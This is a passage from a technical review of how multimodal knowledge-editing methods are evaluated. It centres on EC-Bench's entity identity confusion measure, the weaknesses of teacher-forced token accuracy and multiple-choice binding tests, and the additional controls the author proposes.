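Liu and colleagues found that a teacher-forced token score, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, can depend very little on what the model knows. They put 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset for editing language models, to an unedited Llama-3-8B and had another language model judge its answers. The token score was 37.6% on the questions the model got wrong and 40.6% on those it got right. They give the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", where the first word makes the rest likely whatever the question was. The score for complete answers was 0% on the questions the model got wrong and only 0.5% on those it got right, because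 it phrased its correct answers differently from the reference.

EC-Bench also reports the average probability that the model assigns to the correct tokens, with the same corrections along the way. This doesn't remove the problem. If the four tokens of "Joseph Cotten" had probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.99, their average would be 0.44, but the probability that the model would produce the whole name is their product, about 0.0003.

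Token accuracy is more trustworthy near the top of the scale. If a model predicts every token correctly when given the correct ones before it, it will also produce the full name unaided, provided it starts from the same prompt and always chooses its most probable token. It chooses "Joseph" first, which is the token the evaluator would have supplied, and the same holds at each later step. Under those conditions, an efficacy of 99% means that nearly all the edited models would begin their answer with the target name, but it doesn't measure what they would write after it.

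### What happens when the model answers freely

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited text models under more realistic conditions. They added a task instruction to the question, let the model write and finish its own answer, and used another language model to judge whether it was correct. On their new benchmark, QAEdit, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier work. The new questions weren't the main cause of the drop, since the average across three models on the older ZsRE set also fell, from 95.6% under the usual evaluation to 43.8% under the realistic one.

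They then changed one condition at a time on Llama-3-8B. When the prompt was only the question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation made little difference to the strongest methods. Fine-tuning stayed at 100% and ROME fell from 98.5% to 96.7%. WISE fell further, from 90.8% to 76.5%. When the prompt included a task instruction, the same switch lowered fine-tuning from 93.7% to 80.0%.

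Where the answer ends mattered much more. Teacher forcing scores only as many tokens as the target contains. When the researchers let the model continue until it stopped by itself, fine-tuning's score fell from 100% to 20.2% and ROME's from 95.4% to 47.8%. The models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false or irrelevant. When asked who was the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, one model gave the target answer, "Mary Kom", and then added text about her qualifying for the Olympics as a boxer. The extra text is a defect for users, but it isn't evidence that the edit failed to attach the new name.

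The teacher-forced test also leaves out the long reasoning that a reasoning model writes before giving the name in ordinary use. The CRANE study (Huang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 200 VLKEB edits, each made separately. It used a standard model, LLaVA-1.5, and a reasoning model, Vision-R1, with six editing methods: IKE, WISE, GRACE, LiveEdit, fine-tuning and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

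*Grounded Success*, their measure for free generation, requires the target answer and a reasoning trace that explicitly bases the answer on the edit. A language model judges the whole output against both requirements. On Vision-R1, teacher-forced accuracy was 5.5 to 98.8 percentage points higher than Grounded Success. The gap was smallest for IKE on ordinary pictures and largest for WISE on pictures that plainly contradict the edit. On LLaVA-1.5, every gap was under 23 points.

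These gaps overstate the effect of teacher forcing alone. A correct answer counts as a failure if the reasoning never mentions the edit, and there is no obvious reason why a model with changed weights should mention it. A person who has come to believe that a face belongs to Joseph Cotten would just say so. Still, the study identifies three ways in which edits fail when the model has to write its own answer:

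- *Structural collapse.* The edit breaks the format that separates reasoning from the answer. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs had a valid format. With WISE, 68% were repetitive or garbled. IKE, which changes no weights, kept the format in 85.5% of cases.
- *Cognitive dissonance.* The model sides with the picture against the edit, as with the UNAM library. When Vision-R1 saw another photograph of the same entity after fine-tuning, its Grounded Success was 68.7% for ordinary edits and 22.4% for contradictory ones. LLaVA-1.5 put up much less resistance. With IKE it scored 99.7% and 92.3%.
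- *Shallow internalization.* The edit works on the exact input and almost nowhere else. On a third model, Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE scored 91.2% on the original question and picture, 0.2% on a reworded question and 0.3% on another photograph.

Teacher forcing cannot detect the first two, while ordinary generality scores can detect the third. None of the three is a name link. A model with a strong name link can write "Joseph Cotten" fluently, stop in the right place and satisfy any judge who sees only the photograph, the question and the answer. Free generation better measures whether the name appears, but a different question is needed to find out how the model reached it.

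### Saturated benchmarks and the case for keeping them

On the older benchmarks, the standard scores for image edits are already close to their maximum. *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain fine-tuning of LLaVA scores 99.59% for reliability, 99.43% for text generality and 95.48% for image generality on VLKEB. The third figure appears to be a slip. VLKEB's own results for image generality are 99.31% for LLaVA and 95.48% for Qwen-VL, so the LLaVA scores are even closer to the maximum than *MMKE-Bench* suggests. EC-Bench has the same problem. It tests six methods on four models, and efficacy is at least 98.5% in 22 of the 24 combinations.

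Du and colleagues responded with a harder benchmark, MMKE-Bench, which replaces single names with descriptions in ordinary prose and includes edits to the meaning of referees' gestures and to facts about a particular user's belongings. The added difficulty leaves more room to compare methods, but the locality questions come from VLKEB, so they are no more likely to be about the old entity.

There are good reasons to keep reporting the standard scores. An edit that doesn't produce the new name for the edited picture has failed, and other results are hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens. On mPLUG-Owl2, for example, KE has both the lowest confusion score (55.6%) and the lowest efficacy (79.4%) of the five methods that act on the language side. Its edits may cause less confusion simply because fewer of them succeeded.

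Text generality is necessary too, because an edit shouldn't depend on one wording. Image generality is necessary only if the edit should cover other pictures of the same entity. A low locality score can be a useful warning, though a high one proves little. On LLaVA, SERAC scores 2.0% for image locality in EC-Bench. Huang and colleagues had found similar scores in VLKEB and traced them to SERAC's classifier, which misclassifies similarly worded questions about other pictures as questions about the edit. VLKEB's *portability* score, which is based on questions about the new entity's facts, goes further than any of these measures.

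Shared scores also let researchers compare methods, and teacher forcing makes this easy because one pass through the model scores the whole answer without a judge. Papers now differ on whether to rely on it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure because teacher forcing overestimates what a model can produce by itself. Inflated scores can still rank methods correctly, however. *KLOD* (2026) keeps teacher forcing for its main results and checks them by letting models answer freely on 500 text edits, where its main conclusions hold.

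That order is more reliable for some scores than for others. Liu and colleagues ranked ten text-editing methods on two datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.98 for efficacy and 0.88 for generality, but only 0.28 and −0.09 for the two usual locality scores, which compare answers with fixed references. A method's rank on this kind of locality score is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another dataset.

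## Asking about the old entity in text: entity identity confusion

None of the five standard scores depends on how the model answers a text question about Jack Webb. Wu and colleagues built EC-Bench around that question, and they define entity identity confusion (EIC) by the answer. Let $x_{\text{text}}^{(e)}$ be a question, without any image, about who or what the old entity $e$ is. An edit that should rebind a picture from $e$ to $e^*$ shows EIC if

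$$f(x_{\text{text}}^{(e)}; \theta') = e^*, \qquad \text{where } f(x_{\text{text}}^{(e)}; \theta) = e.$$

The condition on the right excludes models that already mixed up the two entities before the edit. (In some other papers, including the bird study by Wang and colleagues, the same three letters stand for an image-captioning dataset.)

Wu and colleagues introduce the fault with an example in which a model mistakes a photograph of Donald Trump for Joe Biden. After an edit, the model correctly names Trump when given the photograph, but it also answers "Trump" to the text question "What is the full name of Biden?" The example shows how the fault would affect the correction of a real error, although the edits in EC-Bench are all counterfactual.

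### What leaving out the image rules out

If an edit changed only the link between a photograph and a person, it would not affect answers to questions asked without the photograph. A text question reaches only the language model, so if the edit changes the answer, the change must come from that model's weights or from something the editing method does with the question's text, such as adding to it or sending it to another model.

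Not knowing who Webb is can't explain the wrong answer either. The question "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" contains his name, so a model doesn't need to know anything about him to avoid calling him Joseph Cotten. Once we rule out that the edit was meant to rename Webb, the right answer is the same no matter how broadly the edit should apply.

Although a high EIC score is evidence of a fault, a low score isn't enough to show that an edit is good. EC-Bench compares the answer only with the new entity's name, so an edit that made the model output gibberish would also score low.

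### How EC-Bench makes its questions

The 1,545 edits in EC-Bench all come from the 3,174 in the test portion of VLKEB. For each picture, VLKEB already included a question that Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write so that the answer would be exactly the entity's name, as in "Who is the actor featured in this image?"

Wu and colleagues then gave each question and the old entity's name to another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, and told it to replace any reference to the image with the name and leave the rest of the question unchanged. Their instructions included four examples, one of which turns "What city of Texas is depicted in the image?" into "What city of Texas is Denton, Texas?" For the Webb edit, the resulting question is "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", and the answer "Joseph Cotten" counts as confusion.

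That question sounds natural, but some of the others don't. "What band is Bee Gees?" and "What Irish county is County Tipperary?" contain their own answers, and it's hard to say what a good reply would be. The rewriting produced "What country's flag is Belgium?" for the edit that turns the Belgian flag into Japan's, and that question barely makes sense. A model might reply with a description, repeat the name or treat the question as a garbled request about a flag.

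Every unedited model gets the same odd questions, so the comparison before and after an edit is still fair. But an odd question might make the fault look more common than it would be in ordinary use. If the wording gives few clues to the answer, the model is more likely to give one it was recently trained on. Separate scores for the natural and odd questions would show how much this matters, but Wu and colleagues don't report them.

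Because the rewriting preserves the original wording, the text question also closely resembles the edited one. Both Webb questions begin "Who is the actor", so the test is sensitive to question triggers as well as name links.

### The scores

Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. All four date from 2023 and have roughly 7 to 10 billion parameters. They are several generations behind current models, so the scores may not apply to newer ones.

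The six methods are the ones described earlier. Wu and colleagues applied each edit to an otherwise unedited model, so the confusion can't come from accumulated edits. Each cell below shows efficacy, then the EIC score, both in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.4 / 26.1 | 29.4 / 31.8 | 25.4 / 24.7 | 32.8 / 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 / 99.1 | 100.0 / 69.7 | 100.0 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
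| MEND | 99.0 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 94.2 | 99.5 / 68.8 | 99.4 / 78.4 |
| KE | 99.2 / 96.1 | 99.2 / 89.9 | 99.6 / 92.3 | 79.4 / 55.6 |
| SERAC | 99.6 / 75.4 | 98.9 / 80.2 | 82.9 / 53.6 | 98.5 / 78.2 |
| IKE | 100.0 / 66.9 | 100.0 / 67.5 | 99.5 / 57.5 | 100.0 / 64.8 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 / 26.1 | 100.0 / 31.8 | 100.0 / 24.7 | 99.9 / 28.3 |

On LLaVA, every method has an efficacy of at least 99%, but EIC scores range from 26.1% to 99.1%. The three methods that change the language model's weights score worst, at 96% or more. After those edits, the model gives the new name almost as reliably when asked about the old entity in text as when shown the edited picture.

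On the other three models, the five methods that act on the language side score between 53.6% and 98.0%. The smallest increase over an unedited model is 27 percentage points, for KE on mPLUG-Owl2. The methods rank differently on each model, with MEND the worst on MiniGPT-4, KE on Qwen-VL and fine-tuning on mPLUG-Owl2. The results are better evidence that the fault is widespread than they are for any ranking of the methods.

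Some of the variation in EIC scores may come from the length of training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl2 for 20 steps and LLaVA for 10, and the EIC scores were 98.0% and 99.1%. They fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 for only 3 steps and Qwen-VL for 2, and the scores were 69.7% and 88.2%. Efficacy was at least 99.4% for all four models, so the longer runs may have continued after the model had learned the new answer. But the models differ in many other ways, and Qwen-VL scored higher than MiniGPT-4 with fewer steps, so training length is only a possible explanation. Varying the number of steps on a single model would test it.

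MEND's scores are more surprising because its training penalises changes to unrelated answers. The penalty seems to work on the kind of question it covers, since MEND has the best text locality of the five language-side methods on three of the four models and is within a point of the best on MiniGPT-4. But the penalty doesn't cover text questions about the old entity, so it does nothing to protect those answers.

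### Reading the numbers

These scores are token accuracies, which start well above zero even for unedited models, so IKE's 66.9% does not mean that it caused confusion on about two-thirds of the questions. The score also leaves out the right-hand condition in the definition, so every question counts, whatever the unedited model answered.

Token accuracy can differ widely from the share of correct answers. In MMEdit, Cheng and colleagues reported both measures for edits to MiniGPT-4's answers about images. Fine-tuning the last layer of the language model got 70.1% of tokens correct, but only 0.1% of answers exactly matched the target. Fine-tuning the vision side gave a similar token accuracy, 72.5%, but 36.3% of answers matched exactly. An EIC score of around 70% could therefore mean that the model gives the full new name for many questions or for very few.

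The unedited baseline allows a rough conversion. Suppose that each edit either causes complete confusion, with every token of the new name correct, or has no effect on the text question. If $b$ is the unedited model's score and $s$ the edited model's, both in percent, then the share of edits that cause confusion is

$$q = \frac{s - b}{100 - b}.$$

On LLaVA this gives 55% for IKE, 67% for SERAC and 99% for fine-tuning the language model. The assumption is crude, because an edit can also make a few tokens of the name more likely without producing all of it. The 55% illustrates the scale but is not a reliable estimate.

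We can interpret scores close to 100% without that assumption. If no name is longer than five tokens, the model loses at least a fifth of the credit for a question when it gets any token of the name wrong. Fine-tuned LLaVA loses only 0.9% of the credit overall, so it must get every token right on at least 95% of the questions. The five-token limit is hypothetical, and longer names would weaken this guarantee. For IKE, the same calculation doesn't guarantee that the model gets every token right on any of the questions.

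The high scores also reflect a wide margin between the new name and the alternatives. In Wu and colleagues' results for the text questions on LLaVA, the tokens of the new name average 98.8% probability after fine-tuning, 96.3% after MEND and 92.1% after KE, compared with 24.0% before any edit.

EC-Bench doesn't test whether the new name would also appear if the model wrote its own answer, but *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* has a related result for LLaVA. After fine-tuning on questions with pictures, the model generated its own answers to text-only questions about the same entities, and 99.7% of them matched the new answer exactly. Those edits changed facts about an entity, so the carry-over into text was intended. The questions that came with the pictures also named the entity, which makes carry-over easier than in EC-Bench. Still, the result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning's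 near-perfect EIC score is just a product of teacher forcing.

### Why the vision-side score is exactly the baseline

Fine-tuning the vision side gives the lowest EIC score on all four models, and Wu and colleagues present it as the best method on this test. Its scores are identical to those of the unedited models to the last reported digit, though Wu and colleagues describe them only as close. The scores have to be identical because a text question doesn't use any part of the model that the edit changes.

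An edit that replaced LLaVA's projector with random numbers would also score 26.1%. The baseline score therefore doesn't distinguish a correct vision-side edit from a destructive one, and the image locality scores suggest that these edits do a lot of damage. For pictures that resemble the edited one but show other entities, only 19.8% of MiniGPT-4's answer tokens stay the same after the edit, compared with 11.8% of mPLUG-Owl2's and 4.0% of Qwen-VL's.

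The vision-side result is still useful as a control. Its efficacy is at least 99.9% on all four models, so an editor can make a model give the new name for the photograph without changing its text answers. A successful edit therefore need not cause confusion. But only questions about the picture can show whether a vision-side edit has made the model recognise the person as Joseph Cotten or has only attached his name to some visual features. EC-Bench asks such questions in its separate tests of the old and new bindings.

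### Confusion without any change to the model's weights

SERAC and IKE don't change the original model's weights, yet they score 75.4% and 66.9% on LLaVA. Because the fault appears across such different methods, Wu and colleagues conclude that it is inherent in how researchers currently define the editing task. They also describe it as contamination of the model's textual knowledge. That description fits fine-tuning, MEND and KE, but it can't be right for IKE, which doesn't alter anything the model has stored.

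IKE's prompt suggests another explanation. EC-Bench builds on code from Huang and colleagues, whose version of the prompt starts with 32 worked examples. The next line, labelled "New Fact", contains the edited question and its new answer: "Who is the actor featured in this image? Joseph Cotten". The last line is the test question, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?"

The prompt doesn't mention Webb before its last line, and there is no photograph from which the model could recognise him. The edit has therefore given the model no link between Webb and Cotten, either in its weights or in the prompt. The prompt does contain an answer to a very similar question, after examples that show the model when to reuse such an answer. The model probably answers "Joseph Cotten" because the new question looks like a reworded version of the old one, which is closer to a question trigger than to a name link.

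The model might instead combine the two lines and infer that the actor in the missing image must be Webb. This would link the two men, but the model would make that link while reading the prompt. In either case, the confusion lasts only while the "New Fact" precedes the question.

SERAC first runs each question through a classifier. Huang and colleagues built theirs from BERT, a small language model that processes only text, so it can't detect whether a question comes with the edited picture, or with any picture. It classifies "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" by its wording, which closely matches the stored edit. If the question passes, the counterfactual model receives it with the stored edit in front, much as a model edited with IKE does.

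How often this happens depends on the classifier, and the one in EC-Bench seems to have been unusually permissive. SERAC's text locality on LLaVA is 43.5% in EC-Bench, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 99.98% with questions from the same general-knowledge collection. The two studies may have scored text locality somewhat differently, since the other language-side methods also have lower scores in EC-Bench than in VLKEB. But a different scoring rule can't explain SERAC's drop, because any question that the classifier sends to the original model gets the same answer before and after the edit, and so gets full marks under any rule. The classifier must therefore have treated many unrelated questions as relevant to the edit.

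*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* reports results for SERAC with a stricter classifier. Text locality on LLaVA was 100%, and only 26.6% of text-only questions about the edited entity got exactly the new answer. That figure is not directly comparable with EC-Bench's 75.4%, because the study used different edits and scored complete answers. It does suggest that a better-trained classifier could remove much of SERAC's confusion.

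So the same EIC score can have different causes. Wu and colleagues are right that the problem lies in the task, in that the edit never includes the text question about Webb. They explain more specifically that the edit creates a false association between the old entity and the new one. This is plausible for the methods that change the language model's weights, but even for those methods the EIC score alone doesn't establish it, because a question trigger would produce the same answers.

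The text locality scores narrow the possible explanations a little. After fine-tuning, LLaVA keeps only 59.3% of its answer tokens on unrelated text questions, so much wider damage could explain some of the confusion. After MEND it keeps 81.4%, and general damage of that size can't explain an EIC score of 97.2%. A narrower trigger could still explain it. A model that had learned to answer every question beginning "Who is the actor" with "Joseph Cotten" would lose hardly any text locality, because general-knowledge questions seldom begin that way. The text question about Lily Tomlin would settle this, but EC-Bench has no such test.

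## Whether the edited model still recognises the old entity

A text question about Jack Webb can reveal that an edit has affected more than the photograph, but not whom the model now recognises in the photograph. To find that out, Wu and colleagues asked the edited models for facts about the person in the picture. Their argument has four premises:

1. When the model sees the edited picture, it gives the new entity's name.
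2. When it gets a text-only question about the old entity, it also gives the new entity's name.
3. When it gets a factual question about the picture, it still answers with the old entity's facts.
4. It rarely answers with the new entity's facts.

They conclude that the model still recognises Webb in the photograph and produces Cotten's name through what amounts to a link between names. The efficacy and EIC scores support the first two premises, at least for the methods that change the language model's weights. The other two depend on two more tests.

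### Two tests of what the picture leads to

*Old binding persistence* tests whether the model still recognises the old entity in the image. In the Webb edit, the model sees the photograph and the unfinished sentence "the man in this image is best known for playing the role of". It must reply with one letter, A for Joe Friday or B for Holly Martins. An answer of A counts as a sign that the model still recognises Webb in the photograph. Wu and colleagues ask about a role because a direct question about identity can't distinguish rebinding from a name link.

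DeepSeek-Chat wrote one such question for each of the 1,545 edits. It was instructed to pick a very simple property of the old entity and to offer the old entity's answer as A and the new entity's as B. The score is the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is A.

*New binding generalization* tests whether the edited model can recall facts about the new entity when shown the picture. For the Webb edit, the question is "Where did the person associated with the individual in the picture pass away?" and the expected answer is "Los Angeles", where Cotten died. The model gets no answer options. EC-Bench has 2,464 of these questions, taken from VLKEB's portability test and scored by teacher-forced token accuracy.

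Rebinding should lower the old-binding score and raise the new-binding score, while a name link should leave both unchanged. Each cell below gives the old-binding score, then the new-binding score, in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.2 / 40.4 | 73.0 / 38.1 | 72.6 / 31.7 | 84.7 / 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 72.3 / 33.7 | 51.0 / 38.9 | 54.0 / 30.7 | 83.6 / 37.2 |
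| MEND | 92.1 / 38.8 | 76.9 / 37.6 | 72.1 / 32.1 | 84.6 / 43.8 |
| KE | 92.7 / 38.1 | 25.7 / 37.0 | 49.6 / 32.1 | 86.1 / 46.8 |
| SERAC | 92.2 / 48.1 | 72.2 / 50.2 | 57.2 / 36.1 | 84.9 / 54.4 |
| IKE | 45.4 / 63.2 | 70.6 / 50.1 | 25.4 / 55.5 | 26.7 / 64.8 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 51.2 / 54.6 | 65.5 / 39.5 | 35.0 / 32.1 | 29.4 / 52.3 |

MEND's results support the argument best. Its edits almost always produce the new name, but neither of its scores changes by more than four points on any model.

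These figures are averages over many edits, but the argument depends on the same edits showing all three symptoms. For MEND on LLaVA, if we again assume that no name is longer than five tokens, the edited model fails to give the full new name for the picture in at most 5% of edits, and for the text question in at most 14%. It gives an answer other than A to the role question in 7.9%. Even if these failures never overlapped, at least 73% of the edits would show all three symptoms.

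On LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2, IKE and vision-side fine-tuning both lower the old-binding score and raise the new one, as rebinding would. IKE's result has a simpler explanation. Its prompt contains the name "Joseph Cotten", so the model can recall facts about him without recognising anyone in the picture. Vision-side fine-tuning doesn't put the name in the prompt, so its scores on these two models are the best sign of rebinding in EC-Bench. On Qwen-VL, however, it lowers the old-binding score by 38 points and leaves the new one almost unchanged. It seems to have stopped the model from connecting the picture to the old entity without making it connect the picture to the new one.

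Wu and colleagues' argument therefore applies to only some methods. They partly acknowledge this by treating vision-side editing as a separate case, but their overall conclusion covers "current MKE methods" in general (MKE is multimodal knowledge editing). The objections in the rest of this section are this reference's own analysis unless a source is named.

### What an answer of "A" measures

Because the old entity's answer is always A, a model that simply prefers the letter A would get a high old-binding score without recognising anyone. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks A with probability $a$ on the rest. Its score is then

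$$s = k + (1-k)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-a}{1-a}.$$

For unedited LLaVA, $s$ is 0.922. This means it gets 84% of the answers right without guessing if its guesses are split evenly between the letters, but only 22% if nine in ten of its guesses are A.

Preferences of this kind are well documented. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that 11 of 13 language models kept answering "A" after the researchers shuffled the options. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) showed models a picture with four descriptions labelled A to D, then repeated the test with the labels running from D to A. When the wrong descriptions were very similar to the right one, LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of the LLaVA model in EC-Bench, chose "A" nearly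 three times as often as it should have, wherever that letter appeared in the list. The preference almost vanished when the wrong descriptions were obviously wrong.

This pattern is a problem for the old-binding test because it suggests that LLaVA defaults to "A" when it is uncertain. An edit that left the model unable to recognise anyone might therefore make it choose "A" more often, and the test would count those answers as evidence that the old binding had survived.

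The preference might still be small here, because the questions are meant to be easy and models differ. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D instead of favouring A. As a control, *SDGBiasBench* (2026) reordered the options and changed their labels when testing InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, on questions without their pictures. Reordering changed how often the model gave each kind of answer, but not the overall ranking of the answers.

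A similar control would work for EC-Bench. If each question appears in both orders, the old entity's answer is A half the time and B the other half. The average score becomes $(1+k)/2$, which no longer depends on $a$.

The existing scores also offer a rough check. IKE supplies the new name in text, so editing a model with IKE should change its score on a test that depends on identity. On LLaVA, the old-binding score falls by about half, from 92.2% to 45.4%. This suggests that its answers depend on more than the letter, although the 32 worked examples in IKE's prompt could also lower the score by disrupting the one-letter format. On MiniGPT-4, the score falls only from 73.0% to 70.6%, even though the new-binding score rises by 12 points. Its choice of letter may therefore have little to do with whom it recognises.

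#### Answers that the question gives away

A model might also choose A because of the wording. DeepSeek-Chat wrote each sentence to suit the old entity, and the new entity's answer sometimes fits it badly. One example in its instructions describes Monte Carlo as "a district of the principality of", with Monaco as A and Morocco as B. Only Monaco is a principality, so a model could choose A without using the picture.

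In other cases, a model can work out the answer from the picture without recognising the entity. For the edit that renames a scene from *The Full Monty*, the choice is between a film about unemployed steelworkers and one about aspiring rappers. A model might pick the steelworkers because of how the men look, without knowing which film it is.

Some options are also wrong. For the edit from County Tipperary to County Waterford, the question asks for the place's province, with Munster as the answer for Tipperary and Leinster as the answer for Waterford. Both counties are in Munster, so a model that had fully relinked the picture to Waterford should answer Munster, and the test would record a surviving link to Tipperary. Another question gives Australia as the Bee Gees' origin and England as the Clash's. The Bee Gees began performing under that name in Australia, but they were born to English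 parents and are widely known as a British group, so a model that recognised them could reasonably choose England.

These are two of only five worked examples that Wu and colleagues print, too few to estimate an error rate. Asking all 1,545 questions without a picture would show how many of the answers depend on wording alone.

### Why new facts rarely appear

Wu and colleagues also compare the two scores directly. They describe the new-binding scores as "consistently and substantially lower" and take this as a sign that the model first recognises the old entity and then reasons from there. However, the new-binding score is higher in 6 of the 24 combinations of method and model. Even where it is lower, the comparison means little because the tests differ in format.

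A model that guesses evenly between two letters scores 50% for old binding. The new-binding questions have no fixed chance level. Unedited models score 32% to 44% on them because of partial credit, even though no edit could have led them to the new entity.

The answer to a new-binding question may also be right for both entities. Wu and colleagues required the old-binding questions to have different answers for the two entities, but they describe no such rule for these. For example, "Los Angeles" is a sensible guess for where almost any Hollywood actor died.

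It is also unclear how high a successful edit would score, because a model that correctly recognises something in a picture often can't recall facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 unedited vision-language models on factual questions about pictures, and kept only the questions where the model had correctly identified the main entity. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, while the language model it was built from answered 30% correctly when given the entity's name in text instead.

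Unedited LLaVA scores 92.2% on two-option questions about entities it is supposed to recognise, but open-ended questions can be far harder for it even when it recognises the entity. The gap between EC-Bench's two scores could come largely from this difference in question format.

Some of the new-binding questions also need more than one fact. VLKEB has only 1,278 portability questions that need a single fact about the new entity, and EC-Bench draws 2,464 questions from the same source. Unless Wu and colleagues split or added questions, nearly half must need a chain of two or more facts. Huang and colleagues found that scores fell for nearly every method and model as these chains grew longer.

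Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of the fourth premise. Their benchmark, MC-MKE, includes only pictures whose entities the models recognised, and new entities for which the models already knew the relevant fact. They also scored complete answers and accepted alternative names. After they fine-tuned the last layer of the language model, InstructBLIP gave the new entity's fact for 9.1% of edits and MiniGPT-v2 for 8.7%, although at least 95% of the edits produced the new name. Fine-tuning the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model gave 38.1% and 16.7%, and a version of IKE without worked examples gave 49.1% and 60.6%.

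A lack of knowledge can't explain why the fine-tuned language models did so badly, so the fourth premise is sound for this kind of edit, even though EC-Bench's scores are weak evidence for it. Nikandrou and colleagues found a related pattern in the newer models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, where 85% to 88% of sampled answers to factual questions about the edited picture stayed the same after the edit.

A model that scores low on new facts isn't necessarily using the old ones. It might be repeating the new entity's name or guessing. MC-MKE doesn't report which wrong answers the models gave, so it supports the fourth premise but not the third.

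A follow-up experiment by Huang and colleagues is harder to interpret. After the edit that renamed the picture, they made a second edit to teach the model the fact about the new entity. On LLaVA, the portability score rose from 30.2% to 74.8% after fine-tuning the language model, and from 40.4% to 70.7% after MEND. The models may have lacked the facts before, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about recognition. But the second edit also trained the models to produce the correct test answer. With SERAC, Huang and colleagues found that the second edit could supply the answer without the first.

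### What the edited layers imply

The location of the edits is a stronger reason than the old-binding scores to think that some edited models still recognise Webb. In LLaVA, MEND and KE change nothing before layer 29, and fine-tuning changes only the last layer, 31. For the same photograph and question, the edited model's hidden states must therefore be identical to the original model's up to layer 28 after MEND or KE, and up to layer 30 after fine-tuning.

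If the unedited model has recognised Webb by that depth, the edited model has too. Venhoff and colleagues' work suggests that LLaVA has usually recognised what is pictured by then. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict what a picture shows from the hidden states at each layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. The pictures showed 50 kinds of object instead of named people, so this is indirect evidence about faces.

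New facts rarely appear for the same reason. By the time the edit takes effect, the model has already processed the photograph as one of Webb. To answer "Holly Martins", the last one to three layers would have to replace Webb with Cotten and also retrieve Cotten's role, which is much harder than changing the name the model outputs.

The old-binding score can also fall when recognition hasn't changed. Fine-tuning lowers LLaVA's score from 92.2% to 72.3%, yet everything before the last feed-forward block still works the same way. The edit must have changed how the model turns the same internal state into an answer. So neither a falling score nor a high one proves whether the old binding has survived.

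KE on MiniGPT-4 is the extreme case. The old-binding score drops from 73.0% to 25.7%, while the new-binding score only changes from 38.1% to 37.0%. Rebinding would have raised the new-binding score, and a name link alone would have left the old-binding score high. Random guessing between the letters would have given about 50%, so it doesn't explain the results either.

The test records only whether the answer is A, so the result has at least two possible explanations. The edit may have shifted the model's preference to B, or it may have made the model start its answer with something else, such as the new entity's name. The second seems plausible because this edit changes much of the model's output even for pictures of other entities, where only 15.7% of answer tokens stay the same. Reporting how often the model chose A, B or neither would distinguish these cases.

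### From recognition to a name link

Even if the model still recognises Webb, that recognition may not be what leads it to Cotten's name. A question trigger would also leave recognition intact and produce the same answers: "Joseph Cotten" for the photograph and the text question about Webb, and Joe Friday for the role question. All four premises would then be true even if the model had no association between the two men.

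A text question about a third person would test this, but EC-Bench has none. Image locality offers some indirect evidence because many of its questions resemble the edited one, so a broad trigger should lower the score. After fine-tuning, LLaVA's image locality is only 24.3%, so the edit changes most answers about other pictures too. Because the damage is so widespread, there is little reason to attribute it to a specific link between Webb and Cotten.

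After MEND, image locality is 86.8%. A trigger that affected every question about who or what a picture shows would have changed far more answers, so MEND's edits must be more selective. This makes a name link more likely for MEND than for fine-tuning.

But the locality tests could still miss a narrow trigger. The Webb edit's locality question is about a university, so it wouldn't set off a trigger that responds only to "Who is the actor". A trigger might also work only when no other picture contradicts it. MEND's training penalty covers unrelated pictures, so that penalty could suppress the trigger in the locality test but not in a text-only question that resembles the edited one.

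After a MEND edit, LLaVA very likely still recognises the old entity. A name link is a good explanation for the new name, though a narrow trigger is also possible. Recognition is just as likely to survive fine-tuning of the language model, but that edit changes so many other answers that a name link is only one possible explanation. IKE and vision-side fine-tuning need separate explanations.

### The missing controls

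Most of the missing tests would need little new material. The table uses the Webb edit to show what each one could establish.

| Added test | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| "Who is the actor Lily Tomlin?", in text alone | "Joseph Cotten" points to a question trigger. An unchanged answer favours a name link. |
| "Who played Joe Friday in *Dragnet*?", in text alone | "Joseph Cotten" points to a name link, because the question leads to Webb without using his name or the edited wording. |
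| The role question with the options in both orders | If the model keeps choosing A, it is following the letter and not the role. |
| The role question without the photograph | If the model still chooses Joe Friday, the wording or the letter is enough to produce the answer. |
| "Where did Joseph Cotten die?", in text alone | A wrong answer means that the model can't be expected to give this fact for the picture. |
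| An open question about Webb's facts, with the photograph, before and after the edit | This would allow a fair comparison with the open questions about Cotten. |

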